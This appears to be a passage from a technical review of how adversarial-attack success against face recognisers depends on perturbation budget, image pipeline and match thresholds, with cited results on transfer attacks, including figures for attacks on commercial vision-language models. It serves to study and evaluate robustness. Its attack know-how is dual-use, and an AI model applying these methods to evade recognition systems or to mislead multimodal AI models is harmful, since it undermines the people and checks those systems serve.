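The ℓ2 change allowed by an ℓ∞ budget is largest when every pixel value changes by the full ε. Its ℓ2 norm is ε × √n, where n is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 values, and √37,632 is about 194, so a budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.0314 × 194, or about 6.1. The same budget allows up to about 1.7 on a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels and 12.2 on one of 224 × 224.

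The conversion does not work in reverse, because an ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels. With an ℓ2 budget of 6.1, an attacker could turn 12 pixels from black to white. This changes 36 values (three color channels per pixel) by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 distance of √36 = 6.

Yang and colleagues divide their ℓ2 figures by √n so that they can compare models with different input sizes. The results look like ordinary ℓ2 norms but are much smaller or larger, depending on the pixel scale. For example, their median of 0.75 for a recogniser with JPEG compression is on a 0 to 255 brightness scale. For a 112 × 112 colour image, √n is about 194, so the equivalent ordinary ℓ2 norm on a 0 to 1 scale is 0.75 × 194 / 255, or 0.57.

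Image size can matter under the ℓ∞ norm too. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a sum whose total effect is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values, so the effect grows with image size if m stays the same. Redgrave and Czajka's results fit this. At a budget of 1/255, the accuracy of an undefended classifier of 224 × 224 bird photographs fell from 73.72% to 0.15%, while the classifier of 32 × 32 photographs still reached 39.15%. But the bird classifier was a different network and had to distinguish 200 species rather than ten kinds of object, so image size may explain only part of the difference.

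Face studies also apply the budget at different stages. Yang and colleagues alter the cropped 112 × 112 pixel face, while Parlayıcı and colleagues mostly alter a 256 × 256 pixel photograph that the system then shrinks. A budget of 8/255 is a different test in each case, because shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels and can cancel part of the change.

### A transfer attack at six budgets

Parlayıcı and colleagues measured how the success of one transfer attack depends on ε. They took 300 portraits from FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs, and altered them with 50 steps of the momentum iterative method. They then compared each altered portrait with its original and averaged the results over four target recognisers, each with its threshold set for a false match rate of 1%.

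| ε | Attack success rate | Average gain per extra 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.2% | |
| 12/255 | 25.2% | 5.5 points |
| 16/255 | 59.6% | 8.6 points |
| 21/255 | 84.5% | 5.0 points |
| 26/255 | 93.2% | 1.7 points |
| 32/255 | 96.3% | 0.5 points |

The attack hardly ever works at 8/255 and nearly always works at 32/255, so the conclusion of a paper that tested only one of these budgets would depend on which one it used.

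The success-rate curve is flat at small ε because the similarity has to fall from 1 to a threshold between about 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the recogniser, before the decision changes. Most of the portraits cross this threshold between 12/255 and 21/255, so a small increase in ε in that range adds many successes. By 26/255 only a few resistant portraits remain, so the rate has little room to rise.

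Budgets at either end of the curve can hide real effects. Passing the same portraits through a more realistic front end lowered the success rate by 2.7 points at 8/255, 22.2 points at 16/255 and 5.2 points at 32/255. The average similarity changed by roughly the same amount at all three budgets (0.030, 0.037 and 0.028), so the choice of budget alone could make the front end look unimportant or very important.

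Other transfer attacks produce a similar curve. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacked three commercial AI models that describe images. With 300 steps, the average success rate was 4.0% at ε = 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. With 50 steps, the rate at 16/255 was only 29.0%, so cutting the steps weakened the attack about as much as halving ε.

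*BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of many attacks on image classifiers, found that every attack succeeded more often as ε increased. The success curves of most transfer attacks were nearly parallel, so these attacks would rank in much the same order at any budget. The exceptions, which draw recognisable features of another category into the image, need a fairly large ε to work.

### White-box attacks at the same budgets

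An attacker with full access to the model reaches the maximum success rate at a much smaller budget. The undefended recognisers that Yang and colleagues tested typically failed at 1/255 to 2/255. At 8/255, nearly every face pair fails on any undefended model, so the test cannot show which model is more robust. The same problem appears in Redgrave and Czajka's object classifiers, where two undefended networks of different sizes scored 39.15% and 37.51% at 1/255, but both scored 0.00% at 8/255.

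To rank undefended recognisers under white-box attack, testers need budgets of about 0.5/255 to 3/255. Only an attacker who can bypass the image file can use the lower part of that range. Adversarially trained recognisers typically failed at about 10/255 in Yang and colleagues' tests, so 8/255 is a more informative budget for them.

Even at a fixed budget, the drop depends heavily on the attacker's access to the classifier. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, attacked an undefended classifier of 64 × 64 photographs with BIM at 8/255. Its accuracy fell from 76.37% on clean images to 0.03% when they computed the attack on the classifier itself, and to 1.69% and 4.67% when they computed it on two other convolutional networks. When they used a vision transformer, which has a very different design, accuracy fell only to 39.69%. The reported drop at 8/255 could therefore be anything from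 37 to 76 percentage points.

### Where 8/255 came from

The budget of 8/255 became standard in research on small photographs of objects. Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017 to train and test a CIFAR-10 classifier. A year later, Athalye and colleagues tested that defence at ε = 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded to three decimal places.

Many later researchers kept ε at 8/255, which at least lets readers compare their results. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, justifies the value by precedent, calling it "similar to all previous works". For grey images of body tissue, it lowers ε to 3/255 to keep the changes hard to notice and avoid altering what the image shows. Yang and colleagues also used 8/255 to train their defended face recognition models.

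Face privacy research often uses larger budgets. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran most of their transfer attacks at 16/255, and an earlier privacy method they retested defaults to 12/255. At 8/255 they would have had very few successes to study. None of these values is based on a measurement of what an attacker on a face system can do.

### What people notice

Researchers usually justify a small ε by saying that people would not notice the change. Human studies have produced conflicting results on whether people notice it at 8/255.

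Redgrave and Czajka showed each of 330 people ten bird photographs, each in five versions (the original and one for each of four budgets), and asked whether each image had been altered. People nearly always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Detection was easier than it would be in ordinary life because the participants had seen examples of altered images, knew what to look for and saw several versions of the same photograph.

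People found altered images much harder to spot in another study, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which asked them to sort 50 images into altered and clean. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also mislabeled more clean images at 8/255 than at 16/255, so some of the 27.4% were probably lucky guesses.

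In the 2019 paper on pose estimation, 36 people compared original and altered images side by side. They scored each pair 1 if the two images looked the same, 2 if they could see a difference and 3 if the difference was annoying. The average score was below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and above 2.5 for 16/255 and 32/255.

These studies differ in their images, attacks and instructions, and none involved face photographs. They still give reason to doubt Mollard and colleagues' claim, based on their own visual comparison, that their changes to face images at 51/255 are imperceptible. That budget is more than six times the one at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted over 80% of altered images.

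Two changes with the same ε can also differ greatly in visibility. The study that asked people to sort 50 images compared four attacks, all at 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images, all of them altered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because each person had to pick half the images, the average had to be 50%, so the percentages rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people would notice them in practice.

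Visibility depends partly on where the change falls. *VIP* (2025), which uses adversarial changes to hide parts of an image from AI models, reports that changes stand out most in uniform regions. A change with the same ε might therefore be easier to see on a smooth cheek than in hair. *Location Matters* (2026), a method for protecting portraits, limits the number of changed pixels as well as ε, and discourages changes in the parts of the face where people would notice them most.

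Researchers also measure distortion automatically. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and patterns, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, and equals 0 for identical images. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The average LPIPS at the same budgets was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40. The paper does not call any of these changes imperceptible, since a distortion score does not establish what a person can see.

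LPIPS scores are easier to interpret when compared with those of familiar edits. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured an average LPIPS of 0.067 for its attack at 8/255. Re-saving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and a two-pixel crop followed by resizing gave 0.074. The attack was visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

On faces, an attack with a larger ε can distort the image less. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared an attack that used a budget of 16/255 for every pixel with one that gave each pixel its own budget, up to about 26/255. The uniform attack had an average SSIM of 0.641 and an LPIPS of 0.318. The per-pixel attack did better on both, at 0.890 and 0.112, because it concentrated its changes on the face and left the rest of the photograph closer to the original.

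### Average and peak budgets

When an attack varies the budget across the image, a study may report the average instead of the peak. Suppose one attack changes four pixel values by 16 steps each, and another changes them by 32, 16, 8 and 8. The average is 16 in both cases, but the ℓ∞ norm is 16 for the first attack and 32 for the second, and the ℓ2 norm rises from 32 to about 37.5.

Parlayıcı and colleagues compared a uniform budget of 16/255 with one that averaged 16/255 but was larger near the centre of the face and smaller towards the edges. The attack succeeded in 60.1% of attempts with the uniform budget and 92.9% with the face-weighted one.

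The 32.8 points cannot all be credited to the placement of the changes because, as the researchers point out, the face-weighted budget had a peak of 32/255, which made it twice as large under the ℓ∞ norm. In their sweep, attacks with a uniform budget of 32/255 succeeded 96.3% of the time. The face-weighted version did nearly as well with half the average change, but the experiment does not show how well it would do with a peak of 16/255.

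The average and peak changes can also give different impressions of visibility. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), the researchers judged by eye when the changes from two attacks became visible. One attack's evenly spread changes became visible at a peak of about 15 brightness steps, while the other's uneven changes became visible only at a peak of about 100. The average change was about 15 steps in both cases. This was an informal judgement on a few examples, but it shows why a limit on the peak alone is a poor guide to visibility.

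### Errors in measuring the change

Testers can check whether an attack stayed within its budget by subtracting the original image from the altered one and finding the largest difference. The check is unreliable if they use the wrong version of the original.

Parlayıcı and colleagues made this mistake and then corrected it. Before the attack, they shrank the 1,024 × 1,024 photographs in one of their datasets, CelebA-HQ, to 256 × 256 pixels with bilinear resizing, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. To measure the change later, they had to shrink the originals again. When they did this with bicubic resizing, which weights the neighbours differently, an attack with a budget of 16/255 appeared to have changed some pixel values by 53/255.

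| Method used to shrink the original | Largest measured change | Images apparently over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear (correct) | 16/255 | 0 of 600 |
| Bicubic | 53/255 | 598 of 600 |
| Lanczos | 71/255 | 600 of 600 |
| Nearest pixel | 177/255 | 600 of 600 |

The extra difference came from the resizing, mostly at places such as sharp edges where the methods disagree. The altered images were the same in every row. The error changed the researchers' comparison of similarity scores between front ends by only 0.0009 at most. A paper can therefore report a distorted ε alongside otherwise sound results, and readers may not notice.

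The researchers could identify the correct resizing method because they knew the budget, and only bilinear resizing brought the largest change back to exactly 16/255. The same check is easier when the exact originals are available. In the paper on vision-language model confidence, it showed a largest change of 0.0314, or 8/255, in every set of results.

### Stating and choosing a budget

A study should state the norm, the scale of ε, the size of the altered image and the stage at which the attacker altered it. It should also specify the attack, its number of steps and the attacker's access. For example, a study might report that "true match rate fell from 98% to 39% under 20 steps of white-box BIM, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 on the aligned 112 × 112 colour image". The study should also give the match threshold and, if the budget varies across the image, its average and peak.

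Results at several budgets, including the steep part of the curve, let readers pick the budget that fits their own situation.

Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets deserve more attention because a human operator could spot the larger changes. This makes sense if someone looks at the images. An organisation with human reviewers could show them faces altered at several budgets, on their usual screens and with their usual time limits. It could then test the system up to the largest change the reviewers often miss.

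If no one looks at the images, visibility does not limit the attacker. Someone who uploads a file to a fully automated service can use 16/255 or 32/255 as easily as 2/255, unless the software detects the change. For such services, testers should extend the curve to large budgets and include any automatic checks that the real service uses. A person who alters their own photographs before posting them online is limited by how much damage to the picture they will accept.

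An attacker standing in front of a camera usually cannot set individual pixel values. They can wear glasses or make-up, which may change a small area by far more than 8/255, and the lighting and camera then alter the result. A pixel-budget test is therefore not a good model of that attack at any ε.

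## What the image pipeline and the match threshold do to the result

Even with the perturbation budget, attack and recogniser fixed, the same altered image files can give very different success rates depending on the image pipeline and the match threshold.

Most of the evidence comes from research on facial privacy, which studies how people can alter their photographs before posting them so that face recognition software cannot link the pictures to them. Privacy researchers call this form of dodging "protection". Their protection rate is an attack success rate, so 90% protection means that the recogniser failed on 90% of the altered photographs, and a drop in protection means that the recogniser has become more robust.

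### Why the same file gets a different score

Many laboratory tests shrink the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size, whereas a deployed system shrinks only the aligned, cropped face. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared the two procedures on 256 × 256 pixel photographs. Shrinking the whole photograph to 112 × 112 reduces its width by a factor of 2.3. The aligned crop starts from a region about 199 pixels wide, so its width is reduced by a factor of 1.8. The face is therefore 1.28 times as wide in the aligned crop, and the software samples the original at different points.

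The sampling points matter because adversarial changes often alternate from one pixel to the next. Suppose an attacker changes eight neighbouring pixel values alternately by +8 and −8. Software that keeps every second value, starting with the first, retains four changes of +8, as the attacker intended. Starting with the second value leaves four changes of −8, and averaging neighbouring pairs cancels the changes to 0. The face looks much the same in all three versions because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

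### Seven detectors and four resizing methods

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested the detector and the resizing method separately. The researchers altered ten photographs of each of 300 people with three attacks: the momentum iterative method and two published privacy methods, LowKey and TIP-IM. The attacks had full access to the recogniser, an ArcFace model, but were built for a particular detector and resizing method, which the system did not always use. The researchers set the match threshold separately for each setup to give a false match rate of 5%.

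The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time when the assumed detector was the right one. The table shows LowKey's success rate for four of the seven detectors.

| Detector assumed by the attack | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses Centerface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
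| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% |

The largest drop in success rate was from 100% to 22%, for an attack that assumed Centerface against a system that used OpenCV. When the attack assumed OpenCV and the system used Centerface, the success rate was 92%. All three attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time when they assumed OpenCV, whichever detector the system used. Using a detector the attacker did not expect is therefore an unreliable defense, since the attacker may happen to assume one that makes the attack work against most others.

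The resizing method made little difference. Croft and colleagues tried every pairing of four resizing methods, with one used to compute the attack and one used by the system. LowKey's average similarity between an altered photograph and its original stayed between −0.59 and −0.45 across all pairings. However, the momentum attack barely worked when computed with nearest-pixel resizing, leaving the similarity at 0.87 or higher whichever method the system used.

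In these tests, the system cropped each altered photograph using the box the detector had found on the original. A real system would run the detector on the altered photograph, so Croft and colleagues also tried this with MTCNN. The perturbation shifted the box slightly, so that it overlapped the original box by 93% to 94% on average. This weakened the LowKey attack, raising its average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the attack was designed for the same detector.

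The study used photographs from a collection that was already aligned and left out the alignment step, so it covers only part of a deployed front end.

### What front ends researchers use

Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment, and also surveyed how researchers tested thirteen privacy methods published between 2021 and 2026, reading the released code where they could. Seven methods shrink the whole photograph, although one of these uses photographs that were already aligned. Four crop the detector's box without aligning the face. One, TIP-IM from 2021, detects and aligns the face. The paper on the remaining method does not describe its front end. The evidence is weaker for three methods because their developers released no evaluation script.

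Success rates measured with different image pipelines are not comparable, even if the papers name the same dataset and threshold. Two of the papers tested AMT-GAN, an attack that adds make-up to a face, on the same photographs and at the same nominal thresholds. One reported a success rate of 77.0% against the recogniser IRSE50, and the other reported 53.3%. Across four recognisers, the results differed by an average of 15.3 percentage points, and neither paper documents the choice that caused the gap.

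### Success through a realistic front end

To measure the effect directly, Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same altered files through both front ends. They used 1,000 portraits and two transfer attacks. The plain attack was the momentum iterative method, with a budget of 16/255 for every pixel. The stronger one, from their earlier work, was the attack that gives each pixel its own budget, up to about 26/255. They set a separate threshold for each recogniser and front end, at a false match rate of 1%.

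| Recognisers | Attack | Success, whole photograph | Success, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard networks | Plain | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Four standard networks | Per-pixel budget | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Three newer networks | Plain | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Three newer networks | Per-pixel budget | 75.5% | 35.1% |

On the four standard networks, the plain attack lost 56% of its success. Through a realistic front end, the recognisers fail on about a quarter of the altered files, not on most of them as the whole-photograph result suggests. The stronger attack lost only 7% of its success, but it had a higher peak budget, so the two losses are not directly comparable.

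The 56% loss depends on how the researchers scaled pixel values when they computed the attack. Code in this field often scales them differently from how a network's developers intended, and one of the substitute models had received wrongly scaled images. When the researchers repeated the attack with the proper scaling for each substitute model, the loss was 36%.

They also checked whether the drop in attack success came from comparing each altered photograph with its own original, which a real system would seldom do. For 142 people, they compared the altered photograph with up to nine other photographs of the same person and counted a success only if none matched. The plain attack's success rate still fell by 27.5 points through the realistic front end, compared with 37.5 points with the original as the reference.

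### Which step causes the loss

The researchers then added the steps of the realistic front end one at a time, using 300 photographs. Each figure is the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Step added | Plain attack | Per-pixel budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling at the new scale and position | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmarks found on the altered photograph | +1.8 | +3.8 |
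| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Resampling accounts for most of the loss and the crop for little, even though the crop discards 39% of the photograph. These shares are approximate because they depend on the order of the steps and because the researchers reset the threshold after each one.

The last step made both attacks more successful. The perturbations moved the detector's landmarks by about 2.6 pixels, which left the face slightly misaligned and harder to recognise. Croft and colleagues, by contrast, found that a shift in the detected box weakened their attacks, because they had fitted the perturbations to one crop. Parlayıcı and colleagues had fitted theirs to the whole photograph.

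Two further experiments separated the effect of the sampling points' position from the effect of scale. Moving the points by half a pixel of the shrunken image, with nothing else changed, cut the plain attack's success against one recogniser from 66.0% to 10.5%. The same move lowered the stronger attack's success by at most 3.5 percentage points on any recogniser. Enlarging the face reduced the stronger attack's success much more. Against one recogniser, it succeeded 95.3% of the time with the face at the expected size, 71.0% at 1.28 times that size and 52.3% at 1.47 times. The plain attack had already lost nearly all its success at the expected size, because its sampling points had moved.

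The two attacks differ in this way because most of the plain attack's change is fine detail that alternates between neighbouring pixels, like the +8 and −8 in the example, while most of the stronger attack's change is smoother.

These results fit with Croft and colleagues' finding that the resizing method hardly matters. Their four methods differ in how they blend pixels from the same crop. In the later study, the result depended on which part of the photograph the software sampled and at what scale.

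Shared sampling points can also make transfer between networks look stronger than it is. Three of the four standard recognisers take images of 112 × 112 pixels, so when testers shrink the whole photograph, all three sample it at the same points. The fourth, FaceNet, takes 160 × 160. Forcing FaceNet to use the same points as the others increased the plain attack's loss through the realistic front end from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Part of the attack's earlier success had come from matching sampling points rather than a weakness common to the networks.

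A realistic image pipeline can raise an attack's success as well as lower it. TIP-IM fits its changes to the aligned face, and its success rate rose from 17.8% on whole photographs to 42.9% on aligned crops. It ranked last of four attacks on whole photographs, 42.4 points behind the next, but on aligned crops it beat the plain attack despite a smaller perturbation budget.

### Newer recognisers and commercial services

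The results for the newer networks are averages over three recognisers that no attack used as a substitute model. A separate run with somewhat higher averages gives a rate for each recogniser. On aligned crops, the plain attack succeeded 0.6%, 0.7% and 5.9% of the time. The stronger attack's rates varied much more, at 20.5%, 25.8% and 73.1%.

To check that their own alignment code had not caused the drop, Parlayıcı and colleagues ran another 300 photographs through eight front ends, including the complete detector, aligner and recogniser from a widely used software library. The plain attack succeeded on 41% to 75% of whole photographs, depending on the recogniser, but on 3% to 24% with any of the aligned front ends. A repeat on a different computer changed individual rates by up to 6.3 percentage points but did not change the direction of any difference.

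They also sent about 100 altered photographs to each of two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition. The laboratory columns show results for an older network, IR152, on the same photographs.

| Attack | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, aligned crop | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Per-pixel budget | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |

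Over four attacks, the aligned laboratory test predicted the Face++ results with an average error of 7.2 points, compared with 31.7 for the whole-photograph test. The near-perfect agreement on the plain attack is partly luck, because with 99 photographs the 95% interval around 13.1% runs from 7.1% to 20.2%.

For Rekognition, the average prediction error was 23.8 percentage points with the aligned crop and 48.2 without it. Even with the aligned crop, the test predicted a 72% failure rate for the stronger attack, while the service's actual rate was 18%. The age of the laboratory network may explain much of this gap, as two of the three newer recognisers gave rates of 20.5% and 25.8%. The researchers could not inspect either service, so they could not separate the effects of its front end and its recogniser.

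The Rekognition figures use a threshold of 80 out of 100. On 300 pairs of different people, no score exceeded 10, so the researchers could not identify a single threshold that gives 1% false matches. The stronger attack's success rate rose from 7% at a threshold of 10 to 32% at 90. Amazon recommends a threshold of 99 where accurate matches are important. A higher threshold makes dodging easier, so these attacks would succeed at least as often at 99 as at 90.

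If an attack ignores a deployed system's front end, its low success rate is weak evidence that the system is robust, because attacks that account for the front end recover most of the lost success. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests on aligned crops, accounting for it raised the success rate from 24.4% to 74.6% for the plain attack and from 86.0% to 98.2% for the stronger one.

### Borrowed thresholds

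A match threshold is valid only for a particular recogniser, front end and type of photograph. To set one, testers score many pairs of different people and pick the score that only a chosen share of the pairs exceeds. Parlayıcı and colleagues used 500 unaltered photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. For a false match rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that about 1,247 of those pairs exceed. Changing the front end changes the scores, so testers then need to set the threshold again.

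Ten of the thirteen privacy methods reuse the same four thresholds, one for each standard recogniser. These thresholds trace back to code from July 2021, which labels them as giving 1% false matches. None of the papers explains which photographs or front end produced the thresholds.

| Recogniser | Inherited threshold | Correct for aligned crops | Correct for whole photographs | False matches with inherited threshold, aligned | False matches with inherited threshold, whole |
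|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The inherited thresholds suit aligned crops fairly well but are too low for whole photographs, because shared backgrounds and framing make the embeddings of different people more alike. The 500 photographs had no names attached, so a few pairs might have shown the same person. The researchers repeated the test with 500 named people and found false match rates of 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs.

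Papers that use the inherited thresholds on whole photographs understate the success of dodging and overstate the success of impersonation, because those thresholds are too low. For example, an attacked whole photograph with a similarity of 0.35 on MobileFace would be a match at the inherited threshold of 0.302 but a non-match at the correct threshold of 0.402. Using the inherited threshold would therefore count a successful dodging attack as a failure, or a failed impersonation as a success.

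Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published make-up impersonation attacks on whole photographs, and correcting the match thresholds more than halved the measured success rates. AMT-GAN's fell from 30.2% to 14.1%, and DiffAM's fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. These figures all come from the researchers' own runs. They could not reproduce the 75.8% that DiffAM's developers had published, even with the released code.

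The threshold also changes the apparent effect of the front end. With the inherited thresholds, AMT-GAN seemed to lose 12.8 points when the researchers switched to aligned crops. With the correct thresholds, it lost 1.3 points, which could be chance, and DiffAM gained 8.1. The evidence that a realistic front end weakens attacks therefore applies to dodging but not to impersonation, which is the main concern in access control.

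*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the inherited thresholds to test an attack that edits a portrait so that it matches another person. It also reports scores for the unaltered portraits. Depending on the recogniser, 1.6% to 23.1% of these already matched the target person, so they would have counted as successful attacks without any editing. The test had only four target people, so the high rates may partly reflect whose faces they were.

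A threshold set carefully on one collection of photographs can still fail on another. Apila (2026) studied this problem for European border checks in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*. Developers of these systems may lack access to real travellers' photographs and use computer-generated faces instead. A threshold that gave 0.1% false matches on one generated collection gave 2.39% on another. A threshold that gave 0.1% on the second collection gave 0.0006% on the first.

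Apila then tested morphs, which blend photographs of two people so that both might match the result. The recogniser matched 73.4% of the morphs to the less similar of the two people with the threshold from the first collection, and 13.6% with the threshold from the second. The recogniser and the morphs were the same, and both thresholds had a nominal false match rate of 0.1%, so reporting only that rate would omit the main reason for the difference. Apila tested a single compact recogniser, and other models might be more or less sensitive.

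*On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each recogniser, using people who do not appear in the evaluation. In its study of demographic differences, NIST used one fixed threshold across groups, but reported that the threshold was set to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons on a set of mugshot pairs, so readers can judge whether it suits other photographs. A vendor's documentation may not be enough to judge this. Face++ documents one of its thresholds as having a false match rate of 0.1%, but in Parlayıcı and colleagues' test the rate was 1.7% on 300 pairs.

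### Comparing front ends without a threshold

Because thresholds cause so much trouble, Parlayıcı and colleagues also compared front ends with a measure that does not need one. Let s be the cosine similarity between an altered photograph and its own original, and let τ be the match threshold. The margin by which dodging succeeds is

m = τ − s

which is positive when the system rejects the pair. Both s and τ depend on the front end, so moving from whole photographs to aligned crops changes the margin by

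m_aligned − m_whole = (τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (s_aligned − s_whole)

Part of this change has nothing to do with the attack. An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 with itself under either front end, so its margin changes by τ_aligned − τ_whole. Subtracting this amount leaves

Δcos = s_whole − s_aligned

and both thresholds have disappeared. A negative value means that the altered photograph stays closer to the original through the realistic front end, so the whole-photograph test overstated the attack.

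Suppose the match threshold is 0.40 for whole photographs and 0.29 for aligned crops, and an altered photograph scores 0.25 whole and 0.35 as a crop. Its margin, the threshold minus the score, falls from 0.15 to −0.06, a change of −0.21. An unaltered photograph's margin would change by −0.11. The difference between these two changes is −0.10, which equals the altered photograph's whole-image score minus its crop score (0.25 − 0.35).

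Δcos still works when success rates are close to 0% or 100% and have little room to change. In the test of six budgets, the front end's effect on similarity stayed nearly constant while its effect on the success rate varied widely. Δcos also helps to confirm the reversal for TIP-IM, which had a Δcos of +0.184, compared with −0.046 for the plain attack with the same budget and number of steps.

A buyer cannot tell from Δcos how many decisions would change. Δcos is zero for an attack that leaves the similarity at 0.9 through both front ends and for one that lowers it to 0.1 through both, but the first would almost always fail and the second would usually succeed. In Croft and colleagues' results, LowKey photographs made for one detector had an average similarity to their originals of 0.39 in a system with the OpenCV detector and 0.56 in a system with Dlib. The attack succeeded more often in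 the Dlib system, 96% of the time against 66%, even though the similarity was higher there, probably because that system had a higher threshold.

The same shift can also matter more on one recogniser than on another. Scores for different people have a standard deviation of about 0.06 on one of the newer networks and 0.16 on FaceNet, so a shift of 0.10 is about 1.7 standard deviations on the newer network and 0.6 on FaceNet. An average over recognisers can hide differences between them. For the stronger attack, the average Δcos on the four standard networks was −0.013, but the values for individual networks ranged from −0.099 on IR152 to +0.136 on MobileFace.

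The simple formula also requires the original photograph as the reference. If testers compare the altered image with a different photograph of the same person, the unaltered pair no longer scores 1, and its score may change with the front end. They would also need to measure and subtract that change.

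## What benchmarks have found for face recognisers

A fair comparison of recognisers uses the same attack, front end and rule for setting thresholds for every model. In 2020, Yang and colleagues made such a comparison of 15 ordinary recognisers, nine defended ones and two commercial services. Many of these models are now out of date, so their individual scores matter less than the patterns across them.

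### Ordinary recognisers

The test used LFW's standard list of 6,000 pairs, half of which show the same person twice. The researchers aligned and cropped each face to 112 × 112 pixels before attacking it, so that these steps could not weaken the perturbation. They set each model's threshold to the value that worked best on LFW, then used 20 steps of BIM to find each pair's minimum perturbation.

On clean images, the 15 models got 98.2% to 99.7% of pairs right. Depending on the model, the median ℓ∞ change needed was 1.06 to 1.78 brightness steps out of 255 for dodging and 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. A typical attack on these models therefore needs little more than one step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

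Yang and colleagues conclude that a recogniser's network design affects robustness more than its loss function, the quantity minimised during training. Eleven of their models can be used to check this conclusion. Seven have the same loss function but different designs, and five have the same design, IResNet50, but different loss functions (one model is in both groups).

| Network design | Loss function | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Dodging, median ℓ∞ change (out of 255) | Impersonation, median ℓ∞ change (out of 255) |
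|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | CosFace | 2.9 | 99.3% | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| MobileNet | CosFace | 3.8 | 99.4% | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | CosFace | 1.8 | 99.2% | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | CosFace | 1.5 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| MobileFaceNet | CosFace | 1.2 | 99.5% | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50 | CosFace | 40.3 | 99.7% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| IResNet50 | CosFace | 43.6 | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |
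| IResNet50 | AM-Softmax | 43.6 | 99.2% | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| IResNet50 | SphereFace | 43.6 | 99.6% | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| IResNet50 | Softmax | 43.6 | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| IResNet50 | ArcFace | 43.6 | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 |

For dodging, the results vary more across designs (0.61 steps) than across loss functions (0.37 steps), which supports the claim. But for impersonation, they vary more across loss functions (0.49 steps) than across designs (0.32 steps).

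Even the 0.37 gap between the CosFace and AM-Softmax models may have little to do with the loss function, since the two losses have the same formula, as the researchers note. The gap must come from something else, perhaps the settings or chance variation in training. The benchmark has only one trained model per combination, so it cannot separate such effects from those of design or loss.

The advice to choose a larger network is also only partly right. Among the models trained with the CosFace loss, the two largest did best, but the smallest, MobileFaceNet, came third and beat networks up to three times its size.

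A second conclusion is that accurate recognisers are not substantially more robust. Across all 15 models, clean accuracy had a correlation of about 0.73 with the median change needed for dodging, so the more accurate models did tend to resist dodging better. The correlation was only about 0.33 for impersonation. Network size may explain part of the link, since the large networks were usually among the most accurate. The conclusion still holds in absolute terms, because even the best model typically failed at changes of less than two brightness steps.

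In the benchmark's white-box results, impersonation was easier than dodging for 14 of the 15 models, all except FaceNet, although the benchmark describes impersonation as harder. This is partly because the researchers chose the thresholds for overall accuracy. A door or login system would use a stricter threshold, which makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

### Filters that clean the image

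Three of the nine defended models alter the image before it reaches the recogniser. One applies JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and possibly part of the perturbation. Another reduces the number of brightness levels, and the third randomly resizes and pads the image. The table gives the median ℓ2 change for dodging, divided by √n and measured in brightness steps. The last row shows an adversarially trained model for comparison.

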